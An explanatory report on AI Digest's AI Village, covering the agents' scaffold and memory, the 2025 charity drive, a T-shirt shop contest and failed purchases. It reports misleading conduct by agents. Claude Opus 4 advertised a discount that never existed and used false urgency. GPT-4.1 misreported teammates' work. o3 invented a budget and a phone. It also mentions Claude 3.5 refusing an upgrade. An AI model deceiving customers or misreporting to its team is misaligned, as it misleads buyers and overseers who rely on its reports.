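# Charity fundraising, merchandise sales and attempted purchases by AI agents in the AI Village

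## How the AI Village works and what records it leaves

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models from several companies each get a computer, share a group chat and pursue goals in the real world. Anyone can watch on a website. The nonprofit AI Digest has run it since April 2025, originally as Agent Village. Some goals have involved money. The models raised $1,984 for two charities in spring 2025, according to AI Digest's public timeline, and that summer they made $255 in profit from four competing merchandise shops. A newer group of models repeated the charity drive in April 2026 and raised $510. Models also occasionally tried to pay for things.

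### Who runs it and where the idea came from

AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, makes explainers and demonstrations of what current AI can do. Its June 2025 funding application, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, lists a team of three: Adam Binksmith, the director; Zak Miller, who leads on the Village; and Shoshannah Tekofsky, who writes posts and handles outreach. The staff choose the goals, run the software and occasionally step in.

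The idea came in large part from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* and pitched the project to Sage in August 2024. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming it all. Sage's staff started smaller, with four agents that shared one goal and ran for about two hours a day. The first four were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI.

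Kokotajlo calls the Village a "qualitative benchmark" for what agents can do, and tend to do, on their own (*My pitch for the AI Village*, 2025). He compares it to a row of pictures that successive versions of an image generator made from the same prompt, which show far more of the progress than a score would. He gave $100,000, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $550,000 to Sage for AI Digest (*Sage AI explainers*). Kokotajlo conceded that the results might also help AI companies find and fix their models' weaknesses, and some commenters under his post thought this a good reason to be wary of the project. Tekofsky argues for the Village in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* on the grounds that ordinary benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, so they don't show what an agent does with an internet connection and an instruction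 as loose as "raise money for charity".

The Village's daily running time increased to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. By 2026 it had more than 15 agents. Staff usually split them between two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest.

### One turn of an agent

An agent in the AI Village is a language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, that runs in a loop. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the loop. The Village's server sends the model a prompt that begins with a staff-written description of the agent's situation and tools, along with a reminder of the current goal. Next comes the agent's memory, a block of text that the agent wrote itself, followed by recent chat messages and the agent's own recent actions, with the thoughts it recorded as it took them. The model replies in a set format that picks a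 tool from a menu, for instance "click at these coordinates", "type this text" or "send this message to the chat". The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot of the agent's computer and includes it in the next prompt. The loop repeats until the session ends.

The software around the model that does all this is called the scaffold. Most of what an agent learns about a shop or donation page comes from screenshots the scaffold sends it. If the agent clicks slightly off target or mistakes one number on the screen for another, nothing corrects the error unless the model notices it in the next screenshot.

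In 2025 the agents very often misclicked. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The AI Village*, Binksmith said the Claude models were fairly good at locating buttons on the screen, while older models from other companies often missed them. Staff therefore gave the non-Claude models a tool that returns the coordinates of any element they describe. The agents could also avoid clicking by running text commands on their Linux machines. They rarely did so at that stage, though Binksmith suspected it would sometimes have worked better.

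### Memory, and how facts get lost

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a few hours of clicking would exceed that limit. About every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to use a tool called "consolidate". The agent then writes down what to keep from the current session, the server adds this note to the end of the agent's memory, and a new session begins with the updated memory in the prompt. Once the memory passes a certain length, the agent has to shorten it. Staff urge it to keep as much as it can and do not allow extremely short rewrites.

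That is the 2026 arrangement. When the agents ran the first charity drive and the shops, they could add a line to memory after each chat message or computer session, and the same model compressed the text when it got too long.

Either way, an agent can lose a fact by never writing it down or by cutting it later when it shortens its notes. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that drops its Twitter account from its notes and never tweets again. The agent might recover a lost fact if another agent brings up the subject or if it comes across its own old project files. It can also ask a search tool a question about a range of dates, which a second AI answers from the chat transcript of that period. But the agent has to suspect that something is missing before it will search.

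Rewriting can also distort facts. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, traced one odd belief of Gemini 3.1, a Google model, back through its memory. The agent had sensibly noted some discussion threads to avoid because the agents in them were only talking to themselves in circles. After compression, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Memory carries over from one goal to the next, so such a mistake can persist after the task that produced it has ended.

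### How money reaches the projects

The agents' first goal was a charity drive because they began without bank accounts. In the comments under *My pitch for the AI Village*, a member of staff wrote that "make as much money as possible" had been a leading candidate for the first goal. The obstacle was security, because the public can watch the agents' screens and read their memories, and staff thought the agents were very prone to leaking account details. Gemini had tweeted its own Twitter password the day before. Binksmith's launch post, *Introducing the AI Village*, mentions access to money only as something to try later, perhaps as a reward for tasks that viewers set.

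What the agents did have was an identity on the web. Staff gave each one a Google Workspace account, with a Gmail address that also works as a login on many other sites, and some agents used it to join Twitter, Substack and the merchandise service Printful. (Later on, an agent also needed staff's approval before writing to strangers.)

To collect donations, an agent sets up a page on a fundraising platform and publicises the link. Donors pay the platform, which passes the money to the charity, so the agent never holds it. The agent can read the running total like any other visitor. The agents used JustGiving in 2025 and Every.org in 2026. Their page for the second drive, AI Village (2026), states that every donation goes directly to Doctors Without Borders.

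The shops worked differently because they had costs. Printful is a print-on-demand service that makes and ships a T-shirt only after a customer orders one, so the seller needs no stock or starting capital. Printful charges the seller a base cost for each item, and the seller's profit is what remains of the sale price after costs. This suited the agents, which had no money. They also had no advertising budget, according to the AI-written account in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. When a site required human verification, the agents could use Binksmith's details, according to a passing mention by Gemini 2.5 Pro in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. Staff could check the Printful accounts directly.

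So in both kinds of project an outside company kept a count of the money, whatever the agents believed or announced about it.

### Which records to trust, and for what

The best evidence for an amount of money is a figure that a person took from one of those outside accounts. The clearest case is the message that opens AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), a page of the Village timeline. In it, Binksmith told the agents on 16 July 2025 that he had reviewed their Printful accounts, and he gave the revenue, profit and number of orders for each shop. His figures total $255 of profit on $979 of revenue. He also corrected agents who had the wrong number of orders for their own shops.

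Staff's blog posts are less reliable than this. Staff know the Village better than anyone, but they cannot watch all of it. The first charity drive produced 60 hours of footage on five channels, and Tekofsky says staff drew their general observations from software summaries of it. The posts also round figures, sometimes badly. Tekofsky's review of 2025 describes the agents "making $200 in sales" from their shops, which matches neither the revenue nor the profit in Binksmith's message. AI Digest also wants an audience, as its funding application makes plain, which gives staff a reason to favour funny failures over uneventful afternoons. These problems don't make the posts unreliable on the main events, but a checked total is better evidence where the two disagree.

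The timeline also carries a narrative summary of each goal, which needs more caution because a Claude model wrote it. Each summary comes with a notice that it might contain inaccuracies. The summary of the shop competition, for example, says Gemini never managed to list a product, but Binksmith found four orders in Gemini's account. According to the documentation in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the model that writes the summaries does not see inside the agents' computer sessions and has to rely heavily on what the agents said in chat, which probably explains such errors. The documentation advises researchers to treat the summaries as secondary, but they are still useful for following the order of events and finding the right day.

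The agents also leave their own posts and messages, which can be inaccurate. For example, staff published Gemini's article about its shop with corrections in the text. Gemini describes a race to list its T-shirt with only a day left. In a note, the editor points out that the shop had been up for 13 days before the end, and that Gemini had listed the T-shirt with five days to spare. AI Digest generally advises treating an agent's narration as a claim and checking it against the screenshots.

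Outsiders have been able to do that checking since 2026, when AI Digest opened the full transcripts to researchers. The collection holds about 123,000 chat messages, 37,000 computer sessions and 1.14 million turns in those sessions, along with screenshots and the agents' written memories. A researcher can follow an agent to a shop's order page, see what was on the screen, and compare it with what the agent then told the others. Staff review each access request by hand, and they have removed passwords, blanked some screenshots and withheld the exact prompts. The scaffold's code is not public either, so AI Digest supplies a dated log of changes. Anyone comparing 2025 with 2026 needs to read this log first to avoid mistaking a new tool or a reworded prompt for a change in the agents.

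Binksmith gives the Village's first day as 1 April 2025, but the timeline and the dataset give 2 April. The day numbers include weekends, when the Village is mostly off, so 2 April 2026 is day 366. This is also why the first charity drive lasts 38 days on the timeline but 30 in Tekofsky's recap. Session hours, the hours for which the agents were running, are a better measure of effort. The drive took 66 session hours according to the timeline and about 60 according to the recap.

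### One run, with one copy of each model

Even good records of the Village cover only a single run. Tekofsky describes its events as "existence proofs", not controlled measurements. They show that an agent can do a certain thing, but not how often it would happen again.

The Village normally has just one instance of each model, with one memory, which makes it harder to tell whether a behavior is typical of the model. During the shop competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept recording interface errors in its notes, then treated its next misclick as another system fault. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have fallen into the same habit, but cannot answer. The agents also affect one another, so a strong model may do worse in the group than it would alone.

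In a comment under *Season recap of the village*, a staff member explained that they were deliberately doing a single canonical run, without trying to reproduce results, because they aimed to present current capabilities in an accessible form. Joel Becker, who recommends grants through the funding site Manifund, found this frustrating. He wrote under AI Digest's application that it was unclear what to learn from the Village, since he did not know how far to trust the set-up and "the effective sample size is tiny". He still put in $71,700 because he thought highly of the project's scientific promise.

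Staff added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a different scaffold, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Over four months, Binksmith and his colleagues noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. Although this is only an impression of one model, it makes a poor scaffold a less likely explanation for the newer agents' failures. It is weak evidence about the agents of spring 2025, and a scaffold designed for one task could still do better.

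Becker's complaint about sample size is valid, and it matters most for comparisons between years. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of similar projects, lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only". That description fits the first charity drive poorly, since any viewer could write to the agents in the chat, but it fits the second much better, since staff had closed the chat to the public. The models and the public's interest in watching AI agents raise money had also changed by then. The fall from $1,984 to $510 is not enough on its own to determine the effect of any one of these changes.

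## The 2025 charity drive: four agents and an open chat

Staff gave the agents their first goal on 2 April 2025: "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". Binksmith repeated that wording a year later in the message that opens AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). The agents could pick any charity. Viewers wrote to them in the open chat from the first session, sometimes to help and sometimes to ask for a game of Wordle.

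### Choosing a charity and opening a page

The agents began by researching charities on the web and writing up their findings in Google Docs, Binksmith reports, and o1 made a spreadsheet to compare the candidates. They relied on GiveWell, an organisation that estimates how much good charities do per dollar. According to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, AI Digest's profile of that agent, it gathered detailed impact figures for several charities, announced them, and then spent more effort announcing that it had done so.

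The agents chose Helen Keller International, which supplies vitamin A to young children in Africa and Asia to prevent blindness and early death. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had told the others that the programme could save a life for $3,500, and they used this figure in their later appeals. Binksmith writes that the choice took "much deliberation", while the AI-written summary on AI Digest's goal page calls the deliberation brief. It can't have taken very long, because Tekofsky writes that the agents chose the charity and set up the fundraising page and Twitter account all on the first day.

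Claude 3.7 opened the JustGiving page and set a target of $3,500, the agents' figure for saving one child. The page, *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International*, lists the organiser as Claude Sonnet, but nothing in the appeal identifies Claude as an AI. Visitors who came from the Village would have known this already, but someone who found the page through JustGiving might have taken Claude for a person.

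Some supporters in the European Union could not donate across the border to this campaign, so the agents later added a page for Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive medicine during the malaria season. This time, in JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, they prominently introduce themselves as a team of AI agents running a "first-of-its-kind" fundraiser. They promise that 100% of each donation goes to the charity, although JustGiving notes on the same page that charities pay it a small fee. The page also has a notice that the charity had neither given permission for the appeal nor reviewed it.

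### Mosquito executives and other publicity

Claude 3.7 ran the publicity almost alone. It posted regular updates on Twitter, and when a viewer suggested a profile picture, it had ChatGPT draw four AI agents in the style of Studio Ghibli. According to the AI Digest profile, Claude 3.7 spent three computer sessions writing plans for Twitter updates before it posted one. But Tekofsky later recalled that the account gained hundreds of followers, and no other agent managed to keep a social media campaign going.

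Near the end of the drive, on 6 May (day 35), Claude 3.7 posted a spoof leaked memo in which the chief executive of "Mosquito Corp" panicked about donations to malaria prevention and told his team that "our Q2 projections are DISASTROUS". The memo was one of its "Mosquito Executives" posts, which got the best engagement of the campaign, according to the AI-written summary. Engagement here presumably means likes and replies, since none of the accounts links a donation to the posts.

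Claude 3.7 also hosted a question-and-answer session and sent out a press release. Tekofsky counts both among its achievements but doesn't mention how many people came or whether any outlet used the release. The Village did get into the technology press, though the press release may have had nothing to do with it. According to AI Digest's funding application, TechCrunch contacted the staff itself and interviewed Binksmith.

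On 9 May, the last day, Claude 3.7 posted a final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. Members of this movement try to give where the evidence suggests a donation will do the most good, so they were a sensible audience for two charities that GiveWell recommends. Claude reported that the two pages had raised $1,984, 28.3% of their combined $7,000 target, and asked for one last push.

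The post contains an arithmetic error. Claude 3.7 says vitamin A costs about $1 per child per year, then claims that $100 would protect about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency, when it would protect about 100. The agent probably mixed up two programmes, since $100 would buy about 67 malaria treatment cycles at the $1.50 price listed a few lines away. A reader replied with a news story about JustGiving's fees and suggested not donating through the site. Three weeks later the post had no upvotes.

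### Seven models in four places

Claude 3.7 was the only agent to stay for the whole drive. Staff replaced the other three as newer models came out. By the dates on AI Digest's timeline, GPT-4.1 took over from GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 from o1 on 16 April, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. (Tekofsky's recap puts the first two changes on the 12th and 13th days, which would be a couple of days earlier.)

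Claude 3.5 mostly attempted the same things as Claude 3.7 and did them worse. On the first day both tried to create a JustGiving page at the same time, and only Claude 3.7 succeeded. This was about as close as the drive came to a fair comparison between two models, though each made only one attempt. A viewer later asked Claude 3.5 whether it would like an upgrade. It refused and promised to do better, but staff replaced it.

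After its work on the spreadsheet, o1 took on Reddit. Many Reddit communities won't accept posts from a new account until it has earned "karma", points that other users award by voting. So o1 began leaving comments to earn karma, but Reddit suspended it as a bot before it could post about the fundraiser. o1's successor, o3, mostly made pictures for the campaign in ChatGPT and the design tool Canva.

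GPT-4o contributed very little. It kept pausing itself, at first for seconds and then for a minute. By the time of Binksmith's launch post, it had paused itself for 12 hours at the start of a session that was only about two hours long. Staff never worked out why. GPT-4.1 stayed active, but it misreported to the others what their teammates had done, abandoned jobs it had taken on, such as opening a Twitter account, and wrote documents that nobody used. Staff eventually prompted it to go to sleep. Gemini's main achievement was getting a banner image to its teammates through the file-sharing service LimeWire after the usual Google Drive links had failed.

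Tekofsky calls Claude 3.7 "unambiguously our top performer", and nothing in the other sources contradicts her. But Claude 3.7 had some advantages besides skill. It had been there since the start, and it had the first JustGiving page and the active Twitter account. Gemini arrived with 12 weekdays left and, like the other replacements, had to learn the project from scratch. Claude 3.5 started alongside Claude 3.7, so the gap between those two is better evidence about the models than Claude 3.7's lead over the later arrivals.

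### From $300 to $1,984

The agents had raised $300 after about a week, according to Binksmith's launch post. By 9 May the Helen Keller International page had received $1,481 from 17 supporters, and the agents reported that the Malaria Consortium page had received $503 from nine.

Staff use the same figures, which add up to $1,984. The second is slightly high, because JustGiving shows $502.26 for Malaria Consortium, making the exact total $1,983.26. Everybody quotes the $1,984 total.

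The agents estimated that saving one child's life costs $3,500, and the drive raised a little over half of that. Donors gave an average of about $76 each. There were so few donors that two or three generous people could have raised the total considerably, but the published totals do not include the size of each gift.

The drive spanned 38 calendar days, only 28 of them weekdays. Tekofsky's figure of 30 days may be rounded, or she may have included the following weekend, when the agents ran for two extra days to review the drive and write a final report.

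The timeline lists the drive's 66 hours as "agent hours", which is slightly misleading. It lists four agent hours for those two extra days, when four agents were in the Village for about two hours a day. Counting each agent separately would give 16. The 66 hours are therefore session hours, and the drive raised almost exactly $30 per session hour, or about $7.50 per agent per hour. Using Tekofsky's rounder figure of 60 hours, it raised $33 per session hour.

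That is less than the agents cost to run. Around the time of the recap, staff estimated that the models and servers cost about $3,700 a month, not counting their own work. Over 38 days this would be roughly $4,600, more than twice what the charities received. When a reader asked about this, staff replied that they wanted to find out how well agents could raise funds and had never meant to show that agents were an efficient way to do it.

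### How much of the money did the agents cause?

Tekofsky titled her recap "Agents raise $2,000". The title is literally true, because the agents chose the charities and set up the pages people donated through. But a person can create a JustGiving page in very little time. Most of the difficulty in fundraising is getting strangers to give, and there is much less evidence that the agents managed that.

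Most of the money came from people who were already watching, Tekofsky wrote in 2026 when she was trying to explain why a second drive had raised only $510. On the last day of the 2025 drive, for example, Claude 3.7 told the others that it had emailed someone called Number72 about an offer of 1 SOL, a unit of the cryptocurrency Solana, for the Malaria Consortium campaign. This was useful work, but Claude was following up an existing offer rather than finding a donor. The money doesn't seem to have reached the JustGiving page, where the total never rose above the $503 that the agents had already reported.

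Much of the audience probably came through AI Digest. Its mailing list had about 15,000 subscribers in June 2025, and its Twitter following had grown from about 800 to 3,800 in two and a half months. One YouTube video that featured the Village had 48,000 views. The agents' own Twitter account had hundreds of followers. The timing of donations is also consistent with this, since about 85% of the money arrived after Binksmith's launch post. This evidence isn't conclusive, because AI Digest had also published a popular explainer in the same months, viewers were already in the chat before the launch post, and people who came because of AI Digest stayed to watch the agents.

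The agents' last appeal is the nearest thing to a test on people outside that audience. When Claude 3.7 posted on the EA Forum, it gave the totals as $1,481 and $503. Those are still the totals, give or take the 74 cents, so apparently nobody who read the post gave through either page. I would not put much weight on a single post made a few hours before the end of the final day, but it did argue for the charities on their merits, to readers who care about that.

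Some readers of the recap doubted that the agents' efforts had made much difference. One suspected that people had given for other reasons, such as pity, and another asked how much of the money came from donors who just found the bots funny. The pity explanation is one reader's guess. Novelty has better support, because Tekofsky names its decline as one reason for the smaller total in 2026. That is still the staff's impression, as they said after the drive that they had not asked donors why they gave.

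AI Digest defends the drive more for the agents' work than for the money raised. Four models that often missed the buttons they were trying to click still chose a charity for sensible reasons, opened a working donation page and kept a public campaign going for more than five weeks. Staff thought this surprisingly good for the time. That assessment can be right even if the agents persuaded few donors. Their activity seems to have helped raise the $1,984 by giving people something to watch and a reason to donate. This is little evidence of whether they could have raised as much from strangers who didn't know or care that they were AIs.

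To separate the two, staff would have needed a comparison, such as a JustGiving page that got the same publicity but that the agents opened and then left alone, or a similar campaign run by an unknown person for two hours a day. When a reader asked how anonymous humans would have done, a staff member declined to predict even whether they would have raised more or less. Being openly AI made the agents more remarkable, but it also put some people off and made it easier for Reddit and Twitter to suspend them. Without such a comparison, the agents' campaigning could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the money, though the donors' ties to the Village and the silence after the last appeal both suggest a share towards the lower end.

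## The 2025 merchandise competition: four rival stores

On 26 June 2025, staff started a competition in which each agent had to open its own merchandise store, and "whichever agent's store makes the most profit wins". Three of the four competitors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had worked together on the charity drive. The fourth, Claude Opus 4, was a newer Anthropic model that had joined the Village in May. The agents had until 1 pm Pacific time on 15 July, which gave them 31 session hours by AI Digest's count, a little under half as many as the charity drive.

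Viewers could still write in the chat at the start. Staff closed it partway through to see which strategies the agents would choose without public advice and how well they would carry them out, according to an editor's note in the article by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### From a design to a profit

All four agents ended up selling through Printful, a print-on-demand service. o3 first tried Redbubble, a rival, but got stuck on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Gemini compared Printful with Printify, another competitor, and found that Printify offered higher profit margins, while Printful did its own printing and promised more consistent quality. Gemini chose Printful for the consistency. That was an odd choice for a three-week contest that staff would judge on profit alone, though it might make sense for a shop that wants repeat customers.

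To sell a T-shirt this way, an agent first opens a shop page on Printful. It uploads a design, places it on a blank shirt, selects sizes, sets a retail price and publishes the listing. When an order comes in, Printful makes the shirt and deducts its costs. On Opus's average order, the customer paid $23.50, costs were $18.25, and Opus made $5.25.

The agents had no stock to pay for, so they risked almost no money. The competition tested whether they could make something people wanted, list it properly, price it and get people to look at it, but not whether they could handle the parts of retail where a bad decision costs money, such as buying stock.

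### Opus won on volume

The margins and amounts per order below are calculated from the revenue, profit and number of orders in Binksmith's 16 July message on AI Digest's timeline.

| Store | Revenue | Profit | Orders | Profit as share of revenue | Revenue per order | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $564 | $126 | 24 | 22% | $23.50 | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $198 | $68 | 8 | 34% | $24.75 | $8.50 |
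| o3 | $111 | $39 | 8 | 35% | $13.88 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $106 | $22 | 4 | 21% | $26.50 | $5.50 |
| All four | $979 | $255 | 44 | 26% | $22.25 | $5.80 |

Opus made almost half of the total profit because it had more than half of the orders, though its margin was well below Sonnet's and o3's. Sonnet made $8.50 an order but got only eight orders, and it needed 15 to win. With eight orders at its usual profit of $5.25 each, Opus would have made $42 and finished far behind Sonnet.

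Tekofsky's review of the year compares Opus's $126 with about $40 for its competitors. The $40 is roughly the average of the other three, but it makes Opus's lead look larger than it was, since Sonnet had $68.

### How each agent sold

Opus relied on the quantity of its writing, posting at least 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish without verifying an email address, according to AI Digest's AI-written summary. Opus's notes from September 2025, included in AI Digest's profile *Claude Opus 4*, list an "internal restriction" on creating social media accounts. If that restriction already applied in June, Opus may have had few alternatives to a site with no sign-up. But Telegraph does little to bring readers to an article, so most people would have needed a link from elsewhere, most likely the Village itself.

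The headlines were urgent. One article said order number 20 would be the most important purchase in AI Village history. Another reported nine orders in an hour and a discount that "Could End ANY Second!" When sales slowed, Opus advertised discount codes, first FINAL5 and then FLASH20. It also spent days writing in the chat as a cackling "dark overlord", a character a viewer had suggested, until Binksmith asked it to stop. Some of the advertising was untrue, most notably a "mystery discount" that never existed.

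The discount codes might partly explain Opus's thin margin, if customers used them. Printful charges the same base cost whatever the customer pays, so a discount comes entirely out of the seller's profit. On a $25 shirt with an $18 base cost, 20% off would cut the profit from $7 to $2.

In another article, "The Evening Rush Hour", Opus claimed that 47% of orders arrived between 5:42 and 7:51 pm, and treated this as a shopping habit it could exploit. That summer the Village ran from 11 am to 1 pm Pacific time, which is 6 to 8 pm in UTC, the standard the Village timeline appears to use. If Opus was also reading its order times in UTC, the rush hour roughly matched the two hours when people could watch the agents live. The percentage is unreliable because Opus had the number of orders wrong, but a peak at that time is what one would expect if viewers were the customers.

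Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Japanese themes and low prices, with T-shirts at $14.99. It made more profit per order than any of its rivals, although the AI-written summary describes its approach as discount warfare. Its average customer spent $24.75, so customers must have bought more than one item, chosen something more expensive than a T-shirt, or paid shipping that Printful counted as revenue.

Sonnet's attempts to reach people outside the Village failed. It emailed influencers at "influencer.jp", which is not a real domain, and the emails bounced. Its advertising campaign never started, so the eight orders must have come from somewhere else. Gemini nonetheless credits Sonnet in its article with "securing marketing collaborations".

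o3 opened its shop only around 8 July, with two products. It tried to promote them on Reddit, where an automatic moderator removed every post, and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, which locked it out. Three Telegraph articles were about all the publicity it managed. Yet o3 took as many orders as Sonnet. They were small ones, averaging under $14, so o3 was probably selling something cheaper than most T-shirts, or at a very low price.

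Gemini sold a T-shirt with a bear in the style of ukiyo-e, traditional Japanese woodblock prints. It had planned a picture of a neural network blooming like a flower, but dropped the idea when viewers flooded the chat with invented news about a boom in bear merchandise. According to the editor of Gemini's article, no other agent went on to sell anything inspired by these jokes. Gemini was wrong about the market, but the bear may have suited its actual customers better, because the people most likely to visit the shop were in on the joke and could buy the shirt as a souvenir.

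Gemini's misclicks delayed its shirt until five days before the end of the competition, after staff had stepped in to help. Gemini did hardly any marketing. On 9 July it published a Telegraph article, "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI", to ask for technical help, not to sell anything.

### Shirts in one size

Staff announced the results and reopened the chat to viewers on 16 July. Within half an hour, viewers had told the agents that most of the T-shirts came in only one size. One viewer, RadicalWasp, had bought a shirt in XS because no other size was available, and could not wear it.

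Printful requires the seller to click a separate button for every size, from XS to 5XL, when creating a product. The agents hadn't done this, and thought the missing sizes were a fault in Printful. Fixing this took much of the next two days. Opus announced that it had fixed all the sizes on one of its shirts, then learned from another viewer that only 5XL had been saved.

That shirt also had the wrong prices. Printful had automatically set a different price for each size, from $32 for a Small to $36 for a 5XL. A user called Zaki told Opus to type 20 into the retail price column, and Opus eventually managed it.

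While editing its shirts, Gemini could not get past a "Continue" button and emailed staff to report a critical bug. A viewer worked out that Gemini had entered a price below the base cost, which Printful did not allow. The mistake did not affect the contest, because Gemini had made a profit on its four earlier orders.

The missing sizes probably reduced sales. For up to two weeks the agents had been advertising clothes in a single size that most people could not wear, and nobody knows how many visitors left because of it. The agents could have noticed the problem in a few minutes by opening their own shop pages and trying to choose a size. Opus wrote 25 articles to promote its shop but seems never to have made this check.

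### Who bought the merchandise

AI Digest's accounts of the contest name only one buyer, RadicalWasp, who bought a shirt in the wrong size because it was the only one available. This seems more like a purchase by a fan who wanted to take part, or to give one of the agents a sale, than ordinary clothes shopping.

Tekofsky writes that viewers often served as the agents' "audience and customers" in the projects that followed the charity drive, including this one. The failed marketing also suggests that the buyers were largely viewers. Sonnet's emails never arrived, o3's Reddit posts disappeared, and Gemini barely tried to promote its store, yet all three made sales. Binksmith's figures do not identify the customers, so some strangers may have found the stores through a search engine or a friend, but there is no sign that an outside source brought in many of the 44 orders.

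Customers paid the four shops $979 in 31 session hours, or about $32 an hour, which is close to the roughly $30 an hour that donors gave in the charity drive. But about 74% of what customers spent went on costs, so the agents' profit came to only $8 an hour. The similarity in hourly spending may be a coincidence, since the audience had changed between April and July.

The competition also allows a rough comparison of order rates that the charity drive did not, because two of the shops had very little effective promotion. Gemini took four orders in the five days after it listed its shirt, or 0.8 a day. o3 took eight orders in about eight days. Opus opened its shop on 30 June and averaged 1.5 orders a day until the deadline. Sonnet took at most about 0.6 orders a day, since its shop opened before Gemini's, which opened 13 days before the end.

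On these figures, a poorly promoted shop in the Village could expect about one order a day. Opus, with its 25 articles, took 1.5 to 2 times as many orders a day as the two latecomers. Sonnet's marketing gave it no visible advantage. The comparison is rough because the opening dates for Opus and o3 come from the AI-written summary, and interest may have risen towards the end of the contest. Gemini's plea for help could also have worked as an advertisement, since it appeared shortly before the shirt went on sale and gave viewers a reason to feel sorry for the seller.

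### How much commercial skill the contest shows

The fairest comparison is between the two Claude models, which both had shops open early. If 32 customers had each picked one of those two shops by coin toss, a split as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur only about once in 140 tries. Pure luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this calculation assumes independent choices, whereas one enthusiast can place several orders and fans of the same contest can influence one another. The AI-written summary attributes Opus's win partly to a surge of early customers, which might have been a handful of people. Opus also had the villain act, so even if customers did prefer its shop, the merchandise may not have been the reason.

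In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky counts the win as part of a wider pattern in which Anthropic's models excel at getting things done in the Village. The two Claude models did finish first and second, but if all four agents were equally good, that would happen by chance in one contest out of six. Evidence for the pattern therefore has to come from the other goals.

The agents differed in how quickly they set up their stores. Both Claude models went straight to Printful and had shops running while Gemini was still trying to log in, although Opus lost more than 75 minutes to a "Create store" button that did not work because the name it had typed was too long. This head start gave the Claude models several extra days of sales in a contest that lasted less than three weeks.

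The mistakes the agents had in common are more informative than the ranking. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the Village as closer to a field site than a formal test, and the T-shirt size problem is a good example of what such a site can reveal. A benchmark on writing product descriptions or calculating margins would probably have missed it. The agents could pick a theme, write pages of copy and discuss profit margins, but they did not check what a customer would see. Since the fault affected most of the T-shirts, more than one agent probably made the mistake. But the four stores were not independent tests, because the rivals kept sharing technical advice and could have passed on a bad habit with it.

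It is still unclear how the agents would have done with ordinary customers. Fans forgave a shirt in the wrong size and may have enjoyed a villain who shouted at them to buy stickers. To sell to strangers, a shop would have needed a product that people wanted for its own sake, and the $255 is weak evidence that any of the four agents had one.

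## Attempts to pay for things

The agents often tried to spend money, but none of the published accounts includes a completed purchase with real money. The transcripts are so long that a small purchase could have been missed. The agents came closest in their shops, where Printful kept about $724 of the customers' payments to cover its costs. Because the money came from these payments, no agent had to enter a card number.

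Three obstacles stopped agents from buying things. Usually they had no money. In some cases they also had no card or account that a website would accept, so they could not have paid even with a budget. And sometimes an agent planned a purchase with money it wrongly believed it had. A prepaid card from staff would solve the first two problems but do little about the third.

### A $7,500 venue and an invented budget

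After the charity drive, staff let the agents choose their next goal, and the agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They began planning during a break in mid-May 2025. AI Digest's AI-written summary of that break lists "imaginary credit cards" among the things that sidetracked them. It gives no details, so it is unclear which agent imagined the cards or what it wanted to buy.

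Once the project was under way, o3 made up a budget and began looking for a venue in the San Francisco Bay Area. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that o3 also invented a phone, which it claimed it would use to call venues. Tekofsky later said that when o3 couldn't find real data, it wrote in a plausible placeholder and then forgot that it was fake. The other agents tended to believe o3 and copy its claims into their own memories, where an invented budget would look much like a real one.

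The agents dropped their plan to rent a venue after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, negotiating by email, learned that it would cost $7,500. AI Digest's goal page, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, names the venue as the Melody SF and gives the quote as $7,500 to $15,500. Even the lower figure was almost four times what the charity drive had raised.

Free venues were also hard to book. The County Fair Building in San Francisco had 280 seats but required an application 30 days ahead. Others required a permit, or proof that the organiser was a tax-exempt charity. The Oakland public library had a suitable free room, but it closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays and the agents planned to start at 7 pm. When the library didn't answer their emails, Claude Opus 4 decided that someone should phone, but none of the agents could make calls. A viewer offered to call, then pointed out that the agents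 could book online.

Money would have solved only some of these problems. The agents were also slow, sending venues a total of eight emails in 26 days. Staff finally told them to stop looking for a venue and use a public park without a permit, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

The AI Village post suggests that the search would have gone much better with one of the Claude models in charge. That is plausible, since the Claudes made up far less than o3 did. But the imaginary budget can't explain the whole delay, because o3 was already looking up free venues on the first day of the project, according to the AI-written summary. Viewers also reminded the agents that they had no budget. On the day of the event, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked for available funds and correctly found none.

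### Pizza from a running group

On 18 June, 23 people came to the park. A viewer in the chat suggested that the agents order food for them, and Larissa Schiavo, the volunteer hosting the event for the agents, proposed cheese pizza. Opus 4 tried to order some. A few minutes later, free cheese pizzas arrived.

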